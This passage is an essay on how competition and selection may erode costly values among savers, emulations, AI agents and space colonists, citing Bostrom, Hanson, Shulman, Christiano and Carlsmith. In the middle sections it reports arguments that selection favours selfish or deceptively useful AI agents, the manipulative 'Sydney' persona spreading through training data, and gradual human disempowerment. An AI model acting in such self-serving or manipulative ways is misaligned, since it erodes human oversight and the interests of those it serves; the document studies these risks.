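The advantage of waiting shrinks as patient savers get richer, because their saving pushes down the interest rate. In Becker's steady state, the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient owner, who then spends all of her interest and gains nothing by waiting longer. For an altruist, that would be the time to start giving on a large scale, if she is still the most patient owner by then. A fund that gives away 1 percent a year grows faster than one that gives away 5 percent, but the wealth of an owner who never spends anything grows faster than either.

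## How competition removes values that do not help survival

A lineage can't spend on growth what it spends on concerts or charity. Between two savers, this affects only who gets rich. It changes what a whole population values if people differ in how much they spend this way, their descendants resemble them in this, and those who spend less multiply faster. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified variation, inheritance and differential growth as the conditions for natural selection. None of these conditions is specific to genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to ideas and web browsers.

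Free copying passes on goals more faithfully than biological reproduction does. A copy starts with all of the original's goals, while children often don't share their parents' tastes. Copying also lets lineages grow at different rates, because each copy needs hardware and a lineage that spends more of its income on hardware ends up with more members.

Variation is less obvious, because exact copying produces none. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make random mutations negligible. But minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities, and the first people to be scanned would differ from one another. Some of them would happily give up leisure to have more copies, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. If all variation came from that first group, value erosion would stop once the members who valued leisure least had taken over.

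### How fast a costly taste disappears

Suppose two lineages start at the same size. One grows at 5 percent a year. The other diverts a tenth of its growth to art and leisure, so it grows at 4.5 percent. After t years, the ratio of their sizes is

artists / rivals = e^(−0.1 × 0.05 × t)

After 50 years, the artists are still 78 percent as numerous as their rivals. After 1,000 years, the figure is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for patient and impatient savers, with art in place of impatience. The next table shows how many years pass before the artists fall to 1 percent of their rivals' numbers.

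| Rivals' growth rate | Artists divert 1% of growth | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 460,000 | 46,000 | 9,200 |
| 5% a year | 9,200 | 920 | 180 |
| Doubling every ten months | 550 | 55 | 11 |

The last row uses the growth rate of the machine workers in Hanson's model. At that rate, a taste that reduces its holders' growth rate by a tenth nearly disappears within a human lifetime, unless they put off acting on it and imitate their rivals in the meantime.

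The table assumes that everyone has income to spare. Once wages have fallen to running costs, a digital worker who earns 2 dollars an hour also costs 2 dollars an hour to run. If she spends 10 cents on music, she goes into debt, and her lineage shrinks unless she owns something besides her labour. Competition does not remove music that makes her work better, because that music is part of her running cost.

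In the example, the number of artists grows enormously, but their share of the total falls. Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual evolutionary outcome, in which the losers run out of resources and die. He still considers the falling share a disaster, because the winners use up matter and energy that the losers would have put to better use.

Steady percentage growth can't last, however. Even settlers who spread in every direction at the speed of light gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. When everything has an owner, one lineage can gain resources only from another. The artists can still keep what they have, and so survive, if their property is secure and they live within their income. Bostrom doubts that they could prevent robbery forever, since their rivals would be more productive and probably stronger.

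### Worlds without anyone to enjoy them

Bostrom describes two outcomes of this kind, without claiming that either is likely. In the first, uploads learn to separate their minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload who needs arithmetic only when she does her accounts buys it from a specialist firm. Later she hires a language module to express her thoughts, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and manages her life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so uploads face pressure to standardize. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

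The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. Most people think that companies and states have no experiences beyond those of the people in them, and that deleting a piece of code does not harm it. If the modules and the systems built from them were also unconscious, the wealth would benefit nobody. Bostrom does not object to machines as such, and a world of conscious machines could be worth a great deal.

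This scenario depends on two unknowns. The first is whether minds work better as separate modules. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that human-sized bundles remain the most efficient. Similarly, companies often do a job themselves rather than buy it in because contracts and coordination are expensive. The second unknown is what consciousness depends on. If every system that plans and monitors itself well enough is conscious, the executive modules would be conscious too.

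Selection against the last conscious owners might also be very weak. If an upload owns a million modules that each cost as much to run as she does, staying conscious takes about a millionth of her budget. If that slows her growth rate by a millionth, then at 5 percent annual growth her holdings would take about 90 million years to fall to 1 percent of a mindless rival's. But a world with one conscious being for every million modules would still be nearly empty of conscious beings.

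In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. He lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the activities that give human life much of its meaning. People evolved to enjoy them because doing so was once adaptive. In a future economy, the fittest worker might do nothing but repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls agents who still enjoy life eudaemonic, and fears that pure fitness maximizers would replace them. This scenario is less speculative than the first because it assumes nothing about consciousness, but it does assume that joyless workers are at least as productive as happy ones, which is far from certain for creative work.

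Fitness can even require giving up one's own survival. Assadi cites, among other works on how competition could change digital minds, Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. It argues that selection among emulations would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, as the cells of a body do. In an invented example, one clan gives every copy an hour of retirement for each hour worked, and another deletes its copies when the job is done. If running a copy costs 2 dollars an hour, the first clan has to charge 4 dollars for an hour of work and the second only 2. Competition then removes the wish to go on living, at least among emulations that have to pay for their running time out of wages. Shulman also saw a possible benefit, because groups that coordinate so well internally might find it easier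 to solve global coordination problems.

### Why evolution kept the peacock's tail

According to Bostrom, evolution preserved extravagant displays because they signalled fitness, so they need not count against the claim that competition removes what does not help survival. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so peahens that prefer one get healthy mates. Human jokes, poems and parties may likewise have advertised a good brain or powerful friends, which would have made them worth the effort.

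Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that costly displays would continue. Many serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Digital minds might also find more efficient ways to prove their quality. Banks already prefer account statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most displays pointless. Some costly signals are also not worth having, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies in the American Northwest where rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

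The argument about auditors seems the strongest to me, though it works best for traits that someone can measure. Inspecting a mind might not reveal whether it will be a loyal partner in unforeseen circumstances. Some wasteful display could therefore survive as a signal of loyalty, but the convincing signal that uses the fewest resources need not be poetry.

### Traps that need no selection

The best-known popular version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander takes the name Moloch from the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for situations in which competitors give up something they value to gain an edge. Once they have all done so, they are all worse off and none has an edge.

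In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns 1,000 dollars a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by 1 dollar, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns 700. But a farmer who switches his off earns 999 dollars and costs each of the others only a dollar. He gains 299 dollars whatever the others do, so the farmers switch off their filters one by one, even if they had voluntarily agreed to keep them on.

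Unlike selection, this process works through farmers responding to incentives, and no farm has to grow, die or leave descendants. It can therefore be much faster than the table suggests, but it may also be easier to stop. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100. Suppose this means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents. The benefit of his filter to the other 999 farms is then worth about 50 dollars to him, much less than the 299 it costs him. On a lake with 10,000 farms, that benefit would be worth about 500 dollars to him, and he would keep the filter on. So a little kindness can sometimes be enough, particularly when the damage affects many people.

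Mild altruism may rescue the people at the lake now, but selection can still erode it over generations. A kind farmer who runs his filter earns 300 dollars a month less than an unkind neighbour. If farms use their profits to expand, the unkind farmers' share of the lake grows.

Alexander also imagines a country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the rules require all citizens to kill anyone who stops or fails to enforce the rules. Effective enforcement traps these citizens, not competition, so the power to coordinate doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Alexander still places his hope in what he calls a Gardener, an entity that optimizes for human values, much like a benevolent version of Bostrom's singleton.

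### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in March 2023. He expects there to be many different AI agents, because companies and armies want them for different jobs. Developers base new systems on earlier ones, and the agents that work best become more common. A user might tell one agent never to break the law and tell another merely to avoid getting caught. The second has more options and will sometimes do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will tend to be selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

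The weak step in Hendrycks's argument is the claim that agents with more options are more successful. People often prefer to deal with someone who can't cheat them, so a constraint that customers can verify may help an agent spread. Customers and developers also decide which systems to copy, which makes the process closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Hendrycks's better point is that buyers reward whatever looks useful to them, so they can also reward an agent that only looks useful. His conclusion therefore depends largely on how well people can check what they are buying, and whether competition leaves them time to do it.

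*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. The argument does not depend on selfish agents. On this account, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AI decide, so people gradually lose their influence even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

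Kulveit and colleagues' most original argument is about culture. Ideas compete for followers, and some spread although they harm the people who hold them. Until now this harm has been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also carry and spread ideas, this limit weakens, and an idea could keep spreading while its human followers suffer. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

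Sydney had variation, inheritance and a way to spread, and nobody planned it. But it did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such cases, so deliberate selection by developers has so far been stronger than this unplanned kind. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, and that the danger is therefore no longer speculative. It cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin evidence for so large a claim.

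### Farming as a precedent

Assadi's historical example was farming, which spread even though it may have made people's lives worse. Diamond (1987), in *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, calls the adoption of agriculture in many ways a catastrophe from which humanity has never recovered. Much of his evidence comes from skeletons, including those at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had about four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and nearly 50 percent more of the tooth defects that malnutrition causes. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

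The life expectancy figures are less reliable than they look. A growing population has more children, so a larger share of its graves hold children, and the average age at death falls even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. Bone damage is also ambiguous. It takes time to form, so someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves a healthy-looking skeleton. The signs of poor diet are harder to dismiss.

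Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* objects that Diamond overlooks the Malthusian mechanism. On this account, farming was a huge improvement in technology that at first raised living standards, and poverty came later, as the population grew to match the food supply. If so, the first farmers may have had good reasons to choose farming, but their descendants couldn't return to foraging because it would no longer have fed them all.

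That makes farming a better precedent for falling wages than for the loss of values. The two are hard to separate in the archaeological record, because population growth both impoverished farmers and helped them displace foragers. Farming eventually led to cities, writing and modern medicine, so an unchosen change can turn out well for people born much later. Bostrom warns against taking much comfort from such a record. Even if life had died out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose before anyone there could think about the question, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of progress.

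### What has protected costly practices so far

Many people today sing in choirs, and countries keep rules that make them poorer. Assadi's example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why competition has not removed such practices. People live far above subsistence, so they can waste some resources and still survive. Technology also changes too quickly for any set of institutions to stay advantageous long enough to take over.

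Wealth lets people survive despite tastes that don't help survival, but it doesn't by itself stop their share of the population from falling. A more important factor at present is that the rich don't use their money to have more descendants. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks, and hardly anyone has that ambition. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would evolve either a direct desire for descendants or an aversion to birth control. Culture could spread such attitudes sooner. Women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, had nine children on average in a 1953 study.

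Rapid change protects some practices better than others. A style of management that works with steam engines may be useless with computers. If the change comes after 50 years, rival styles that grow half a percentage point a year more slowly will have lost only about a fifth of their relative size, and the next technology might favour them. But a concert uses up resources under every technology, so rapid change gives little protection to art and leisure, the things Bostrom fears losing.

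Imperfect inheritance is probably a stronger protection. Suppose that each year a fraction m of the ruthless lineage defects to the artists and takes its property along, nobody defects the other way, and the artists grow more slowly by s. The two forces balance when the artists' share of the total is

artists' share = m / s

If the ruthless lineage's growth advantage, s, is half a percentage point a year and a quarter of a percent of its members defect each year, the artists remain half the population. Over a 30-year generation, about 7 percent of the ruthless lineage's members take up music. If 14 percent do, the ruthless can't keep any lasting share. Human families produce rebels at such rates without intending to, so it isn't surprising that so many costly tastes have survived.

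Free copying weakens this protection in two ways. Exact copies rarely defect, which lowers m, and fast growth raises s. If the population doubles every ten months and making art reduces growth by a tenth, s is about 8 percentage points a year. To keep the artists at half the population, about 4 percent of the ruthless would have to defect every year.

Assadi expects the other protections to end when growth reaches its limits. A fixed stock of resources can probably yield only a limited amount of wealth, and population could then catch up until incomes return to subsistence. If technology also stops changing, competition can continue until the most successful practices have emerged and spread. This outcome could be very far off. But with free copying, Bostrom thinks the return to subsistence could be almost instantaneous, and artists who foresaw it might give up their art before any competitors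 had outgrown them.

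## Whether good values can match ruthless ones

The artists in the earlier example fall behind because they spend money on art while they are still competing. If they gave up art for 1,000 years and invested the money, they would end up as numerous as their rivals instead of 0.7 percent as numerous, and could then make art for as long as their property lasted. The same is true of a race to settle space. An agent with good ends can behave like a locust, using everything it has to expand, and then use what it has gained for those ends once there is nothing left to claim.

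### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, tests this reply on two imaginary civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The two are neighbours and set out at about the same time, and the rest of the reachable universe is empty. An even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, so the value of the outcome depends heavily on how large the Eudaimonians' competitive handicap is.

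Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be at almost no disadvantage. They travel at nearly top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then divert resources to welfare. He gives four reasons why this should work.

1. Good goals weigh very little. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that, or the probe could simply carry a command to obey orders that arrive afterwards. The rest of the probe may well outweigh its data storage many times over, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind.
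2. The race ends. In unlimited space, even a trillionth would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the universe is expanding, and only galaxies within a few billion light years are close enough to reach.
3. Error correction makes the goals far less likely to mutate than genes are.
4. Waste stops paying. Burning resources for extra speed helps most at the start, when each new colony can have many descendants. The Eudaimonians would do some of this too, wherever it left more for happy lives in the end, but they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

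The size of the handicap matters more than anything else here. Suppose the civilizations start 10 light years apart. On the side facing away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a head start of 10 light years, and they stay in front for a distance of roughly

head start / fractional loss of speed

With a loss of a trillionth, the distance is 10 trillion light years, far beyond anything they could reach. With a loss of 1 percent, it is 1,000 light years, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. So the weight of the instructions hardly matters, but any significant speed advantage that Locusts gain by doing things Eudaimonians refuse to do could decide nearly the whole outcome.

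It isn't clear how much the Locusts would gain from being more willing to burn resources. If burning a galaxy wins two that a rival would otherwise get, both civilizations will burn it. If it wins only half a galaxy, the Locusts will still burn it because they have no other use for it, but the Eudaimonians won't, because they would end up with less than they started with. The Locusts therefore have an advantage only when burning uses up more than it wins. The Eudaimonians can match them otherwise, though each galaxy they burn to keep up can no longer hold happy lives.

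Hanson agreed in the comments that a civilization with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources the race leaves unburned. But he warned that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In work on AI, the general form of Shulman's reply is called the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano (2019) considers a world that humans share with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if, like money or computing power, it can later be used for any purpose. "Stealing"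 means copying. The term comes from the mathematics of games, where a proof can show that one player could take over any winning strategy the other might have.

The argument behind the assumption goes back to a 2017 post by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose 100 players with equal resources and the same options compete for influence, and their shares always add up to 1. Ninety-nine of them want the same kind of future. The remaining player can't have a strategy that guarantees it more than a hundredth whatever the others do, because all 100 players could then adopt that strategy and their shares would add up to more than 1. By a standard theorem about contests between two sides, the 99 must therefore have a joint plan that holds the remaining player to no more than a hundredth.

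Each condition in this proof can fail:

- The players need the same options. If humans cannot build AI that serves them as skilfully as another AI serves itself, they can't copy what it does.
- The total has to stay fixed. A player who can destroy resources, or credibly threaten to, is in a different game.
- The good players need to be the large group. The proof doesn't protect a lone good player, and 99 ruthless ones acting together might leave it with nothing.

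The result also concerns only influence, not whether people get what they ultimately want. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, pointed out in the comments that people might capture their full share of influence and still lose most of what they care about, for example if delay matters. Christiano had treated the human taste for quick results as a one-time loss, after which the long-term part of human preferences would compete on equal terms. Dai answered that a one-time loss could still amount to much of the universe's potential value.

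Dai's main objection is that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than one that pursues the user's real goals with all its skill. Christiano replied that a short-term wish can be as broad as telling the AI to make money and keep the user in charge of it. Dai suspected him of defining "short-term wishes" narrowly when arguing that such an AI is safe and broadly when arguing that it can compete. Christiano said he had meant what users would prefer on reflection, which several readers still found confusing. But if the AI has to work out what users would prefer, their control depends on the AI getting it right. Giving users tighter control probably does make the AI somewhat less effective.

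Christiano conceded that strategy stealing could also fail if people hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because doing so seems like a good idea at the time. The group with good values would then shrink, even if its remaining members copied their rivals' strategies perfectly.

### Carlsmith's versions of the problem

Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the question in *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He thinks people who worry about goodness losing to power treat several problems as one, though they need different solutions.

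One question is whether humans can compete as workers. Carlsmith thinks they will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every job, but that human values need not lose out as a result. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it is still guided by the parents' values. AI systems could likewise do all the work in a world still guided by human values.

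That requires AI systems to pursue the right goals, which is the problem of technical alignment. It may be harder to aim an AI at goodness than at something easy to measure, like clicks, and researchers call the resulting handicap an alignment tax. In a shorter version of the talk, according to Schaeffer's notes (*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, 2025), Carlsmith distinguished the taxes of developing and deploying aligned AI from a tax that comes from the values themselves. Better engineering might remove the first two, but the third would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

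Carlsmith also separates out negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off. Examples include Alexander's fish farms, arms races, and a race for space among settlers who would all rather go slower. He is fairly optimistic about these cases because everybody wants the waste to stop, and better technology may make promises easier to enforce. He complains that Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish these cases well enough from the problem he finds hardest.

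Carlsmith thinks the hardest problem is that strategy stealing may fail, so that good values lose even without negative-sum waste. Suppose burning a galaxy gets a settler to the next one 1 percent faster. A machine that wants only paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would sign a treaty with the Eudaimonians against burning galaxies. Locusts have no reason to sign, because they want only rapid expansion.

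Good values might carry several other built-in costs:

- A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while a paperclip maximizer will do whatever works.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a loss and its rival doesn't.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, and an enemy can exploit that.
- An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value saves the cost of keeping their values stable.
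- Some values may simply be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Agents who stop to reflect may lose to those who rush ahead, even if the hasty ones are making mistakes by their own standards.

The success of liberal democracies over the past century is weak evidence against the worry about tyranny, since people have tried only a small fraction of the possible political systems. Theory gives some hope. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell of the Center for the Governance of AI, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can settle into equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare. But this holds only under certain conditions, such as when just two states compete.

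Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair test, because he gets to pick the rival from all possible value systems, and it would be surprising if none of them had any advantage. The process that produces real competitors may never produce a pure locust, which he counts as a reason for hope. But he also thinks an agent that cares even slightly more about growth for its own sake may gain a slight edge. He concludes that the best futures probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values. He also finds the powers this would take frightening, and compares using them to Cronus in Greek myth eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

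### What unrestrained locusts might cost

One commenter on the published talk thinks Carlsmith worries too much. The commenter puts the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80 percent, and infers that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the expected value of the future.

The step from 80 to 20 requires two further assumptions. If locusts destroy a share *a* of the future's value when attack has the advantage, and a share *b* when defence does, then

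expected loss = 0.2 × a + 0.8 × b

The commenter's figure follows if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. But *b* may be above 0, since locusts could still get to some places first. If *b* were 0.1, the loss would rise to 28 percent. If *b* were 0 and *a* were only 0.5, it would fall to 10 percent. A fifth of the future is a great deal to lose, so even the original estimate might justify considerable effort to prevent locusts.

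The same commenter gives roughly a 40 percent chance that an advanced agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If one could, strategy stealing would fail completely, because an agent with very few resources could destroy everyone, and neither copying it nor having good defences would help.

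The loss also depends on what a locust world would be like. Locusts have to build spaceships and outwit other locusts, so Carlsmith expects the serious ones to be extremely intelligent. If such minds are conscious, a locust world would contain a lot of consciousness, perhaps with as much variety as an ecosystem. He suggests people might feel about it roughly as they feel about nature, which some admire and others find appalling. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

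### Goals that survive the race

Waiting works only if someone still remembers its purpose. No human institution has kept its purpose unchanged for even ten thousand years, and Shulman's race lasts billions of years, which is why AI matters so much to his reply.

An invented example shows how much error correction can do. A lineage of probes crosses 10 billion light years and stops every million light years to build new ones, so it copies its goals 10,000 times. If each copying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive the whole journey is about 1 in 22,000. If each probe instead carries eleven copies of its goals and follows the majority, and errors strike the copies independently, the chance that a majority is corrupted at any one step is less than 1 in a quadrillion. The chance of losing the goals over the whole journey is then about 1 in 200 billion.

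The calculation covers only random damage. Eleven copies don't help against a flaw they all share, or against a rival who persuades the probe to abandon its goals. More basically, an instruction to create happy lives can survive intact while the mind that reads it changes its idea of happiness. Probes that never learned anything new would avoid this, but they would probably lose to probes that did. Exact preservation also protects bad goals, including any mistakes people made when they wrote the instructions.

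Stable goals would matter after the race too. In his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge warns against relying on slack, the freedom to depart from the most competitive strategy. He argues that once the pressure eases, values tend to drift at random, mostly in bad directions. A commenter answered that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness either. Millidge mostly agreed, but he thinks it sometimes can, as it did in human evolution. On either view, a civilization that won its share of the universe and then relaxed might lose the goals it had competed for, unless something kept them stable.

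### When waiting doesn't work

The limit on reachable galaxies stops the race to claim territory, but owners can go on fighting indefinitely over what they hold. Suppose a Eudaimonian settlement has a Locust neighbour of equal size that spends everything on weapons. If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, the settlement needs a tenth of its resources for security and can use the rest for happy lives. If defence takes as much as attack, the settlement needs all its resources for security and never gets to create happy lives. An arms treaty won't help if the neighbour enjoys building weapons. Carlsmith grants that a civilization that had restrained itself would also lose to fully grown power-maximizing aliens, though he guesses that none are close enough to matter.

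Other goods can't be postponed. People alive now want decent lives now, and abundance in ten billion years is no use to them. Someone who thinks it wrong to break promises can't make up for a broken one by keeping two later. Suffering is a harder case, because a utilitarian can accept some during the race for the sake of much more happiness afterwards, but someone who refuses to cause any can't copy a strategy that depends on it. One of Shulman's critics suggested that the probes might suffer, and that each one that ran out of energy might feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so their suffering would probably be small compared with the happiness that came later. The critic became somewhat less pessimistic.

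A commenter on Carlsmith's talk noticed that people use "values" to mean two different things. Some values are goals, such as making as many paperclips or happy people as possible, and an agent can pursue a goal by any route. Others are ways of living, like the customs of a traditional culture, which exist only while people practise them. Strategy stealing looks plausible for goals but much less so for ways of living. If a people set aside their religion, music and family life for a thousand years to compete better, they would still have records of all three, but they would hardly have the same culture.

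Imitation can also corrupt goals. Carlsmith notes that agents may come to want for its own sake what they first wanted only as a means, and that competition may reward them for it. A businessman who meant to make his fortune and retire at fifty may still be working at seventy. As long as the Eudaimonians copy the Locusts perfectly, both grow at the same rate, so selection removes neither the Eudaimonians nor those among them who come to love expansion for its own sake. If one Eudaimonian in a thousand converts in this way each year and none ever changes back, half will have converted after about 700 years. Until the time comes to stop expanding, the converts behave exactly like everyone else, so it would be hard to tell from their conduct how many there are.

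## Hanson's model of an uncontrolled race to colonize space

Shulman's race has two contestants whose goals never change. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson starts with colonists who want many different things and works out what kind will lead the expansion after a very long time. Astronomers had usually answered this question by intuition. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves once they have doomsday weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to colonize the galaxy. But even if only peaceful societies set out, their colonies could come to differ, and the faster ones would reach each new star first.

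### The assumptions

Useful matter and energy lie in scattered oases, such as stars, with almost nothing in between. A seed is a probe that lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to one that is still empty. A seed that finds its target taken is too weak to try another.

For selection to work, colonists must have different values, act on them independently and pass them on to the colonies they found. The expansion must also continue for many generations before it meets colonists from elsewhere. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that all oases are alike (he later relaxes this), that technology has stopped improving, and that the space between oases is equally dangerous everywhere.

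### The growth equation and the frontier

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Time from a seed's landing until its colony launches new seeds, including the time the seed needs to stop |
| R(s) | Resources the colony can spend on seeds after time s, once it has paid for a launching facility |
| v, h | A seed's speed and its hardness, which is its ability to survive the flight |
| C | Cost of one more seed, which depends on v and h |
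| x | Distance a seed flies |
| A | In-flight mortality: the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, equal to s + x/v |
| G | Growth per generation: the number of seeds from one colony that survive the flight, on average |
| w | Speed of the frontier |

A colony can pay for R/C seeds, and one in A survives, so

G = R(s) / (C × A)

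At the very front, every oasis ahead is empty and every surviving seed founds a colony. Hanson argues that colonists there must end up with whatever strategy gives the highest speed that a lineage can sustain without dying out:

w = the largest possible x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and only one in ten survives each 10 light years of travel. The next table shows how fast a lineage advances if each colony sends its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to survive.

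| Years at the oasis | Seeds the colony can afford | Length of the flight | Years per generation | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 light years | 120 | 8.3% of light speed |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30 light years | 260 | 11.5% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 40 light years | 380 | 10.5% |

Waiting 200 years is the most successful of these strategies. A colony that leaves after a century can send out too few seeds to reach far, and a third century at the oasis adds too little distance to make up for the delay.

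If colonies waited 200 years but aimed for oases only 20 light years away, ten of their thousand seeds would survive and their numbers would grow tenfold in each generation. However, any colony among them could aim for 30 light years instead and still replace itself, and after 10,000 years its descendants would lead by about 320 light years. As long as colonies at the front more than replace themselves, some can trade the extra survivors for speed, and their descendants become the new front. This stops only when G equals 1, meaning that on average just one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonize another, and the other 999 in the example are lost.

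The example also illustrates two of Hanson's other results. Seeds fly much faster than the frontier advances, because the lineage has to stop and grow at each oasis. Colonies launch seeds only when their growth is slowing down; in the example, the number of seeds a colony could send grows a hundredfold in the second century but only tenfold in the third. Hanson proves this second result for constant mortality, where a surviving seed faces the same risk in every light year. He infers that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slows, which would reverse the historical trend.

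A colony with other interests slowly falls behind. Suppose it spends a tenth of its resources on music and launches 900 seeds instead of 1,000. It can still send them 29.5 light years, because a small cut in distance saves many seeds. Its lineage advances about 1.2 percent more slowly and is 14 light years behind after 10,000 years. By then, faster neighbours will often have taken the oases its seeds were aimed at.

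Biologists have found this kind of selection in insects. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through uniform laboratory landscapes. In some invasions, they kept the farthest-travelling beetles from breeding mainly with one another at the edge. After ten generations, the undisturbed invasions had spread 8.9 percent farther, and their progress was 41 times as variable. A similar experiment with flour beetles, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, also found faster and less predictable spread. A review, *The evolutionary dynamics of biological invasions*, cautions that such selection is harder to demonstrate in the wild, where researchers have to compare populations from the same invasion.

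These results support the mechanism, but the gain in speed was modest. The results also varied, which matters because Hanson's condition gives a single top speed, while real frontiers start from a few individuals and chance can spread a slow trait far. His colonists may adapt faster than beetles, though, because they can calculate the fastest strategy. Given time, one or two lineages determined to win could be enough.

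### What a hardened seed is worth

With such heavy losses, a tougher seed can be worth making even if it takes far more resources. Under constant mortality, a seed that is twice as penetrating faces half the risk in each light year, which reduces A to its square root. If a colony has to launch a trillion plain seeds for one to survive, it needs only a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, and only a thousand if it doubles their penetration again.

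The colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much per seed for the first doubling, and up to a thousand times as much again for the second. Anything else that halves the danger of each light year would justify the same spending. The figure of a trillion is only illustrative, however. In the worked example, where a colony launches a thousand seeds, the first doubling justifies spending about 32 times as much per seed.

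The paper overstates its result for small improvements. It claims that each 1 percent of extra hardness is worth a cost increase of at least A percent, but the equation it relies on gives the natural logarithm of A, which is about 28 when A is a trillion.

### Colonists behind the frontier

Sooner or later, most of the colonized universe lies far behind the front, so what happens there matters more than the race itself. Seeds fall behind through bad luck, and they then face a new problem, because others may already have taken the oases ahead. Hanson describes their choices with one more equation:

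U(here, now) = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(there, later)

U is the value to a colonist of landing a seed at an empty oasis at a given place and time. Q is the chance that the oasis is still unoccupied when the seed arrives, which is 1 at the front and falls with congestion. The equation has no term for anything a colony might enjoy while it grows, so a landing is valuable only because it leads to later landings.

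As congestion rises, each generation stays longer at its oasis than the one before. Colonists also try a wider range of oases and spend more on finding out which are still free. Their urgency falls, meaning that getting one light year closer to the front raises the value of a landing by a smaller percentage.

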